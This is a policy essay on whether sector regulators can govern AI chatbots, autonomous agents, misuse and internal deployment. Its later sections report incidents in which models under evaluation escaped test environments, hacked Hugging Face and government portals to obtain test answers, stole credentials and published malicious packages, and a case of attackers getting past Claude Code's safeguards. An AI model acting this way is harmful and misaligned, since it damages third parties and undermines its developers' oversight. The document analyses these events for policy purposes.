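Supporters of existing law can reply that even a chatbot with no sector regulator is subject to the laws that cover any product. Consumer-protection agencies can punish false claims, as the FTC did with DoNotPay, and injured people can sue. Professional boards can act when software poses as a member of the profession, and in May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint that Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes as the first of its kind by a state medical board.

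The lawsuits have had some effect. In January 2026 the parties settled five cases in which families from four states alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental-health crises. The families said the systems had no way to pass a child in crisis to a human, didn't verify ages and didn't alert parents when a child talked of self-harm. They also blamed features that allegedly encouraged emotional dependence. These claims were about design, so they didn't depend on whether the chatbot had practised therapy. A federal judge in Florida had earlier let product-liability claims go forward in one of the cases, against the company Character.AI.

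A settlement doesn't decide liability, though, and these cases involved the gravest harms, with written conversations as evidence. If the woman goes to bed on a chatbot's advice and has a heart attack, she would have to show that she would have followed better advice and that it would have changed the outcome. A person who loses $1,800 because a draft claim cited the wrong deadline won't find a lawyer to sue over it. Under consumer-protection law, an honest disclaimer is a good defence to a charge of deception, so the wording that takes a chatbot outside sector law also weakens much of the law that is supposed to replace it.

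The case against simply extending sector law is also strong. If every answer about illness needed the FDA's permission, developers would probably block the subject, and hundreds of millions of people would lose help they use every week. *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the advocacy group Free the People, argues that device rules already do harm by confining health assistants to wellness and chronic disease when the models could help with diagnosis. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could save 5% to 10% of American health spending, but the estimate covers AI throughout medicine, so it is weak evidence about chatbots for patients.

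Many people who ask a chatbot about a landlord can't afford a lawyer. Requiring a licence to discuss law or money would also be hard to defend under the First Amendment's protection of speech. England's experience suggests that a country can let anyone give legal advice if it controls who may take a case to court. But the British experiment provided no evidence that patients make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine, at least with the models of 2024.

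A less drastic option is to put duties on the chatbot as a product, whatever the conversation is about. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue, without anyone having to decide whether a conversation was therapy. Something similar could work for medical emergencies. The FDA's discussion paper already lists skills it might test in a medical device, including how quickly a system recognises an emergency, how it handles long conversations that drift out of scope, and whether it refuses too much.

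Such a duty would fall on the company that runs the chatbot, because when a private person decides what to use it for, there is no hospital, bank or employer to hold responsible. This is an exception to the claim that sector rules are enough, but it offers little support for compute thresholds, because a cheap model can give bad advice about chest pain as easily as a frontier model.

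## Agents whose single task crosses several regulators

A chatbot can recommend a better savings account, but an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, can move the user's money into it. In the same afternoon, the agent can also deal with her insurer, her pharmacy and the government, each of which has a different regulator.

Suppose a woman loses her job in March. She gives an agent the passwords to the household's accounts and tells it to sort out the family's affairs until she finds work. The agent does four things:

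- It moves $15,000 of the family's $18,000 in savings from an account paying 0.1% interest to a one-year certificate of deposit at another bank, which pays 4% but charges a penalty for early withdrawal.
- It cancels the health insurance, which the family bought on the government marketplace for $900 a month.
- It applies for unemployment benefit and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.
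- It reorders her husband's blood thinner.

Each step has a sensible reason. The savings will earn $600 a year instead of $15, and Medicaid would make the private insurance unnecessary. But unemployment benefit counts as income for Medicaid, and the benefit and the husband's wages together put the family just over the limit. They now have no insurance and must pay full price for the medicine. Someone who drops a marketplace plan voluntarily generally can't buy another until the next annual enrolment period. The family's lower income might have qualified them for a larger subsidy on the plan the agent cancelled.

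### The rules for each step

American law has an answer for most of what the agent did, but every step has a version where the answer runs out.

| Step | Regulator | Trigger | Responsible in law | Evidence left | No clear answer if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving savings | Bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | An electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Usually the customer | The bank's record of the log-in and transfer | Somebody hijacked the agent |
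| Cancelling insurance | State insurance department, and the federal health department for marketplace plans | The policyholder's request | The policyholder | The insurer's record of the request | Only the agent saw the insurer's warnings |
| Applying for benefits | State benefit agencies, under federal oversight | A signed claim | The claimant | The application in her name | The agent guessed an answer and got it wrong |
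| Reordering medicine | State pharmacy board | A pharmacist dispensing a drug | The pharmacist, for dispensing correctly | The prescription and the pharmacy's record | The agent ordered a dose the doctor had since changed |

The insurance cancellation is probably valid. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains that most states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviews their actions. The association represents retail banks, and its paper grew out of a conference with regulators, technology firms and consumer advocates. Participants could not agree on whether a company meets its duty to give a customer a disclosure if only her agent receives it. An insurer might put a clear warning about enrolment dates on the cancellation page, and the woman would never see it.

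The benefits claim carries the most personal risk. The claimant certifies that her answers are true, and a state can demand its money back if they aren't. If the agent wrote that her employer had laid her off when she had resigned, she signed a false statement without reading it. Whether she also committed fraud normally depends on what she knew.

A pharmacist checks that a prescription is valid and usually looks for dangerous combinations of drugs. But suppose the husband's doctor lowered his dose last month and the old prescription still has refills. The husband knows about the change. If the agent has access only to the pharmacy account, it may order the old dose, and the pharmacist may fill it in good faith.

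In all four cases, the evidence shows an action under the woman's name but not her instruction to the agent or the agent's reasons. The agent's provider may have a record of the whole afternoon, but none of the regulators in the table routinely supervises that company.

### When an agent makes a payment its user didn't want

Suppose the agent had instead sent the $15,000 to a fraudster posing as a bank. If a thief had stolen the woman's password and sent the money, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 would limit her loss to $50 if she reported it within two days of discovering it. The limit would be $500 if she reported it within 60 days, and after that there would be no limit. The bank would have to prove that she had authorised the transfer.

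These limits probably don't protect her from her own agent. If a customer gives someone access to her account, the law generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, this holds even when an agent goes beyond what the customer intended.

The woman would be no better off arguing that the rule was written for people and software isn't a person, because if the agent is only a tool, she made the transfer herself. Her best argument is that a criminal took control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that it read. The exception for people who were given access doesn't apply to someone who got it by fraud or robbery, but it is an open question whether deceiving a customer's software counts as defrauding the customer.

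Credit cards give the customer more protection. A payment is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which may well cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The card networks voluntarily offer further protection, funded by merchant fees. An agent told to find the lowest price may choose a newer payment method, such as a cryptocurrency, because it is cheaper, and the customer may not notice that she has lost the protection those fees fund until something goes wrong.

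Banks have begun to set their own rules for customers' AI agents. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor agents, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan Chase's terms will have a similar effect from 1 January 2027. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026), from the payments news service PYMNTS, describes Wells Fargo's change as the bank letting customers know where they stand.

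*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that banks can't use a contract to make customers liable for more than the federal rules allow, so the new terms work only where a court would have called the transfer authorised anyway. If a criminal hijacks an agent and a court finds the transfer unauthorised, the terms won't protect the bank. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits to test this.

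Regulators have given little guidance on payments by agents. In January the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state ones had issued nothing specific on the subject and had not indicated that they soon would. In June Representative Bill Foster was still asking whether the law was certain about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). The April guidance on model risk left out agents altogether, and the OCC's November framework covers banks' own use of AI, while the household's agent works for the customer. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, says that no law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain in November was written for purchases by agents. The company has an interest in making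 merchants worry, but its claim fits the other evidence.

### Who is visiting the website

The agent also had to log in to four websites whose owners may not have wanted it there. Unlike the agents that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, it had a password and its user's permission. American courts are still deciding whether it also needs the owners' permission.

The main case began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet web browser. Comet includes an assistant that users can tell to shop on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. Perplexity chose not to label the assistant's visits as coming from an AI agent, although a label would have let Amazon block them.

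Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), concluding that Amazon was unlikely to win. It was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents may enter websites for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

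The court's reasoning has three steps:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. That means a person or a company, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
2. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's, so Perplexity didn't enter. The user did, with the assistant's help.
3. The law is mainly a criminal one, so courts resolve doubts against liability. If Perplexity were breaking it, ordinary customers might be guilty of helping.

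The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other law, such as negligence law, and they left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. A company with more control over its agent might also get a different result. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* suggests facts that could matter, including whether the provider's own servers contact the website, whether the provider holds the passwords, and whether the agent acts without a specific instruction.

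That list matters because the outcome could depend on small technical choices by the provider. A visit by an agent running in the woman's browser would count as hers, while a visit by one doing the same job from the provider's data centre might count as the provider's, even though she couldn't tell the difference.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then changed its approach and relied mainly on contract. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, on 20 September and the next day filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge cut some of the new claims but let Amazon pursue those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones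 and iPads, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

Amazon objects that Meta didn't announce that Muse would shop on its site, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon's objections concern Meta's conduct. But the terms Amazon enforces are a contract with the shopper, and Meta never signed them, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out. Amazon also publishes a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, and it turns away 99 agents by name. It can't list Muse because Meta hasn't published a name for it. Meta's engineers wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

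The ruling that protects agent providers from hacking law therefore rests on the same idea as the banks' new terms, that an agent's actions count as its user's own.

### Europe's rules for agents and payments

The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for agents. Its definition of an AI system covers varying degrees of autonomy, so the duties for an agent depend on its use, as they do for any other AI system. Two of the household's steps relate to uses the Act lists as high-risk, namely deciding who qualifies for public benefits and pricing health insurance. Those entries cover the authority that assesses a claim and the insurer that sets a premium. The list doesn't include a claimant's own agent that fills in the form.

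The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine covers an agent that telephones the insurer, but not one that logs in to the insurer's website, where it may not interact with a person. The developer of the underlying model has its own duties under the chapter on general-purpose models, but these don't include checking what an agent does for one household.

European payment law comes closer to the problem. A firm that starts payments from its customers' accounts at other banks needs authorisation from a financial regulator. It must identify itself to the bank each time, and the bank must give it access to the account. If a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank normally refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

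Whether a general agent that logs in as the customer needs this authorisation will depend on how it works. For payments, though, the rules settle in advance who may act for a customer and who pays if something goes wrong. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is still revising its rule on outside firms' access to bank data, and the underlying statute doesn't deal with liability. American states license firms that transmit money, but Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that they designed those licences around human intermediaries.

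### Four separate problems

People who say that agents fall between regulators can mean any of four things:

1. No regulator sees the whole task.
2. Each step can be lawful while the sum does harm.
3. Responsibility is split among the user, the agent's provider, the model's developer and the firm that receives the instruction.
4. Many agents built on one model act alike.

They need different remedies, and a rule that fixes one may do nothing for the rest.

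A single regulator may not have the information to see the whole task. A bank examiner could study the $15,000 transfer for a week without learning that the family had cancelled its insurance on the same day. Even within banking, a bank may know what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that this problem was discussed at a banking conference in November.

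Even a regulator with complete information would have to find a rule that the agent broke, and in the example there isn't one. Customers are allowed to buy certificates of deposit, cancel policies and apply for benefits that they turn out not to qualify for. When a person takes over someone else's affairs, the law imposes a duty that covers their actions as a whole. In Washington State, for instance, a person who holds a power of attorney must follow the other person's reasonable expectations and otherwise act in her best interest. A nephew who held that power and did what the agent did might have to justify his actions in court. It isn't clear that anyone owes the woman this duty when software manages her affairs.

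Incentives make this worse, because the agent may favour a bank that pays its provider for new deposits. A human agent would have to disclose the payment and get the customer's consent. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks, plausibly, that hidden favouritism like this could count as deception under consumer-protection law. According to National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose independent audits, standard labels describing how an agent chooses, limits on self-dealing and an "off" switch. They want lawmakers to act before people come to depend on agents.

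When responsibility is split, each party can blame another. The woman gave a vague instruction. The provider let its agent cancel a policy without asking her. The model, perhaps from a different developer, wrongly estimated the family's chance of getting Medicaid. The insurer accepted the cancellation without a phone call. People at the bankers' conference doubted that many customers would sue over small losses, because suing is expensive and most online services require private arbitration.

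Curl and Rozenshtein suggest putting responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For the insurance, that is probably the agent's provider, which could protect all its customers at once by making the agent ask for confirmation before any step that is hard to undo. The woman is badly placed to prevent the harm, since she used an agent to avoid learning the enrolment rules. Yet the banks' terms and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning both tend to leave her with the consequences. Wang and colleagues would have regulators look at the whole "risk chain" behind a use, including the people and institutions around the AI system, which would at least put all four parties in front of the same official.

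When many agents behave alike, they can cause a problem that one household's case can't reveal. Suppose 200,000 customers of one regional bank use agents built on the same model. An update makes the model slightly more likely to choose certificates of deposit, and in one afternoon each agent moves $15,000. The bank loses $3 billion in deposits without any panic or coordination. Human depositors can also drain a bank quickly. Customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a single day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. But those customers were frightened and talking to one another, which gave some warning.

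Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned of a slower version in which agents move money from accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year, but that is a poor measure of harm because much of it would go to savers. The danger to the public is the speed at which agents could move money. A stock exchange can pause trading because it sees every order, but no one has that view of all the agents moving money.

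If a new version of a model misreads one question on a state's benefits form, thousands of people could file the same false answer in the same week. A fraud investigator might reasonably mistake this for organised fraud.

### What banks, insurers and pharmacies can do

Advocates of sector regulation can answer much of this by pointing out that an agent can't do anything to the household on its own. It needs a bank to move the money, an insurer to end the policy, a state office to accept the claim and a pharmacist to hand over the medicine. All of these are already regulated or part of the government, and can check or refuse the agent's requests. They have also dealt for centuries with people who act for others, such as relatives, accountants and lawyers.

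In October, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said that they don't allow outside agents to log in with customers' passwords, and Charles Schwab said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. The banks still let customers share read-only data, such as balances, through approved connections. Under a policy like that, the household's agent could have recommended the certificate of deposit, but the woman would have had to move the money herself.

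Industry rules could go further. In September, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published principles for purchases by agents, and the Consumer Bankers Association hopes for private rules like those of the card networks. Only 24% of Americans surveyed were willing to let an agent both shop and pay, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

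The law of agency also partly supports the reply. Someone who lets another person act for her is bound by what that person does within the authority she appeared to give. Without that rule, no insurer could safely take instructions from anyone but the policyholder. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, a summary that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways the user didn't expect. Companies are bound in much the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for what it said.

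But the law of agency doesn't only bind the customer to outsiders through her agent's acts. It also requires the agent to be loyal to her and makes it liable to her for exceeding instructions. If the agent is an instrument, only the first rule clearly applies. The woman is bound by the cancellation and can't sue a program for disloyalty. She might sue the provider, if its terms allow it and a court agrees that it owed her a duty.

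So the reply largely settles who is responsible to the receiving firm, which knows whose instruction it followed. It does much less to settle how responsibility is divided among the woman, the provider and the developer. The six banks complained that liability is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the parties.

If the firm knows it is dealing with an agent, refusal also prevents many harmful single steps, including the payment to the fraudster. But an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's computers and has the same permissions. Schwab's figure includes only the attempts it caught.

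The reply does little to address the task as a whole or the harm its steps cause together. A careful insurer can ask "Are you sure?", but it can't know that the family's cash is tied up or that the Medicaid claim will fail. A human broker might have asked about both, and a website can too, but no insurance rule requires the website to ask about a bank account. If each firm checked more, it would ask more questions, but the woman would still learn nothing if the agent answered them.

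Regulated firms can partly protect themselves against agents that act alike. A bank can delay large withdrawals, limit how much any agent moves in a day and keep more cash in hand, and its supervisor can require these measures. They work whichever model caused the outflow. But if 200,000 customers depend on the same model, the bank has no way to find out beforehand. The provider knows how many agents it runs and the developer knows when it will update the model, but neither has to tell the bank or its regulator.

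Relying on firms to refuse agents also has a drawback. A bank that pays 0.1% interest on savings gains when customers leave their money where it is, and Amazon sells its own products to shoppers who use its AI tools. Both have genuine security concerns, but neither is a neutral judge of which agents to admit. If firms block every outside agent, the household avoids the risk but also loses the $585 in extra interest. Europe's payment rules address this by requiring banks to admit authorised firms, so the regulator, not the bank, decides who is fit to act for a customer.

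## Harms with no regulated use: misuse, testing and internal deployment

The household's agent had a user, and it dealt with a bank, an insurer and a pharmacy that answer to regulators. Some AI harms involve no such firm. A criminal may use a model to attack a company, a model may do damage while its developer is still testing it, or a developer may keep a powerful model for its own staff. The use-based approach assumes that risk appears when somebody uses AI in a regulated field, which is doubtful in all three cases.

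### Criminals don't hold licences

A regulator has leverage over a bank because the bank wants to stay in business, but it has none over a thief or a foreign intelligence service. In November 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had got around the safeguards on Claude Code, its programming agent, and used it against about thirty targets around the world. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, according to the national-security journal Just Security.

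Advocates of regulating uses reply that governments should defend the targets of attacks. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* quotes a June 2026 statement in which the security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that attackers already use AI to move faster and that "defenders must do the same".

This is good advice for building resilience, but many targets have no regulator to insist on it. For example, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, has no examiners visiting it as a bank does.

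The Claude Code attacks complicate the arguments of both sides. The group got past the model's safeguards, as critics of model-level controls would predict. But each target could see only the intrusion into its own network, while Anthropic could connect the attacks because they all ran through its product. Developers can watch for misuse in this way only if they run the model themselves, so this monitoring isn't possible when an attacker has downloaded the model.

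The case for regulating by use is stronger for biological weapons than for computer crime, because making a biological weapon takes materials as well as advice. In the United States, laboratories must register with the government before holding listed dangerous pathogens or toxins, and DNA suppliers can screen their orders. Computer crime has no similar point of control, since the attacker already has a computer and the target is already online.

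Controls on materials also have gaps, since a buyer needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. The bigger worry is how much harm a single failure could do, because regulators may not get a second chance after an epidemic, as they did after Waymo's school-bus fault. It is uncertain how much today's models would add to an attacker's abilities, but testing a model before release still seems most worthwhile for this danger, one of the few named in SB 53.

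### Three sets of incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible.

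Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. It gave more detail in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models its users download.

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, from unnamed sources, that Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it well before OpenAI did. OpenAI's own dates fit that account. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance.

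When OpenAI reviewed its other tests, it found an earlier break-in. On 18 June an unreleased model had accessed non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records. OpenAI learned of the access in August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

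OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach of its portal without an email about it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

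Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found:

- A model took credentials from one organisation and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Another model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.
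- A third model broke into another company's web application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The timing differed a great deal:

| Victim | Break-in | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Government involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the EU's AI Office |
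| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | The victim was a government agency |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | Anthropic's account mentions none |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees model developers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes OpenAI's report to the office.

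### Who had power over the tests

No authority had to approve any of these tests. Sector regulators control testing in their own fields. For example, California requires a permit to test driverless cars on public roads, and the FDA has rules for testing risky devices on patients. But a hacking test of a general-purpose model involves neither public roads nor patients, so it falls outside every regulator's field. Australia's government couldn't have objected to a test that took place on another continent without its knowledge.

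The frontier-model rules gave governments slightly more power. Under SB 53, California could sue a large developer that broke its own framework, but the state could not forbid a test. The EU's reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack.

After the attack, prosecutors could investigate a crime and victims could sue, but no public body had a role like the NTSB's in road accidents. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the Medicare access in June. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an outside review, but Waymo could not limit NHTSA's questions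 to a period it chose.

### Defending targets and punishing break-ins

Hugging Face's response to an intrusion is the best evidence that targets can defend themselves. Its AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked the analysis because they couldn't tell an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The case clearly illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point that harm depends on context, though Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

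Most of the other victims did worse than Hugging Face. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, and apparently Services Australia hadn't either. Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual expertise in AI, so it is a poor guide to what a small government office could do.

Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing law is probably sufficient. In a September interview with POLITICO, which the conservative opinion site Townhall (2026) quotes at length, he said that "a lot of the legal frameworks are already here". He wants governments to enforce the law on cyberattacks, adapt it for AI where necessary, and set penalties that reflect the damage and the risk. His view deserves weight because his company was a victim, although it also hosts openly released models and new rules on them could hurt it.

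The main American anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a developer could be liable if it deliberately switched off a capable model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. It relies on a provision that punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage".

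This theory's weak point is that the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers, but he had released the program on purpose. OpenAI had meant to keep its models off the internet, and Anthropic believed its models had no internet connection. Both can say they never intended to enter anybody's computer, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system does the breaking in.

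The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity probably won't protect developers. The court reasoned that the shopper, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's site, but the tests involved only a developer and sometimes its contractor. LawAI wants prosecutors to try the theory and Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause break-ins through their agents. Such a law would need no compute threshold, and Delangue could support it without contradicting himself.

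The reply is that prosecution begins after the damage. Punishment can prevent later harm by making companies careful, and Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards. But the threat of punishment does little during an attack that the company doesn't know its model is carrying out. It also gives a company a reason to keep quiet if it finds an old break-in that the victim never noticed. Data breach laws don't solve this, since they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people, and that organisation may not know about the breach.

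### What developers had to report in California

Of the three states with frontier-model laws, only California had a reporting duty in force in July. All three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds. Three require actual harm, such as injury to a person or a billion dollars of damage, so the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

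Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and the test wasn't designed to produce an attack on a real company. But nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited, so it would be hard to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. They also object that a developer must decide whether an event was deceptive or dangerous before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help people find that out.

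When a developer must report an incident, it must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. SB 53 does not empower the state to demand a technical investigation or a second report. The governor has since ordered officials to recommend changes, including a definition that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report every case in which a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack or escapes their controls, whether or not it does harm. It also proposes letting the state compel records and testimony.

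LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a developer's models. Public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded SB 53's compute threshold. If it didn't, the state wasn't entitled to a report about it, however serious the attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach would avoid this problem.

### The European duty

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but the AI Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, because legislators wrote that part before they added the chapter on models. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

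- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only category that might fit the Hugging Face attack, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed covers them too. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission's interpretation matters in practice because the Commission is the only enforcer.

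A second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An internal-only OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. LawAI thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model involved in the attack, is more likely to have triggered a report. OpenAI released Sol publicly on 9 July, two days before the main break-in. On this reading, Sol's involvement brought the attack within the Act, and the report had to cover the internal model as well.

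Suppose a developer is testing a model it never intends to sell, and the model copies a manufacturer's secret designs from a server in Lyon. The Act's definition probably doesn't cover this, because nobody is hurt and nothing physical breaks, though the Commission's guidelines probably do. Even then, the developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply at all because the model was never on the market.

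In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

Regulators could encourage companies to report incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests also protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. A careless company could then escape punishment by confessing, but regulators would learn about break-ins that neither they nor the victims would otherwise discover. Australia is considering a compulsory reporting scheme for AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told an inquiry there that it would welcome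 one.

### Models that never leave the developer

Rules that apply only when a model is sold or used by a customer don't cover models that developers use internally. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They think the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. If so, regulators who watch only hospitals, banks and employers will be studying older models than the ones developers are using.

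Some internal failures affect people outside the company only later. In July the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If they had used that kind of access to tamper with another model's training, no outsider would have lost anything that day, so nobody would have had a reason to complain. Supporters of use-based rules can argue that internal use is still a use, that outsiders can sue if the model hurts them, and that a loss only to the developer is the developer's own business. That is a fair answer for a crashed server, but it doesn't cover failures that affect outsiders later.

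The closest thing to a rule on internal use is SB 53's requirement that developers submit regular risk summaries. LawAI points out that developers decide which assessments to do, so a company that assesses its risks less carefully has less to disclose. The law also doesn't authorise the state's emergency office to share the summaries with other agencies or the federal government.

The EU is still deciding whether its AI Act applies when a developer uses a model internally. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not provide enough legal certainty. The Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move against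 the developers of these models.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office's strongest enforcement tool is a fine. The Act also lets the Commission request that a developer withdraw a model from sale, but this doesn't help with a model that was never on sale.

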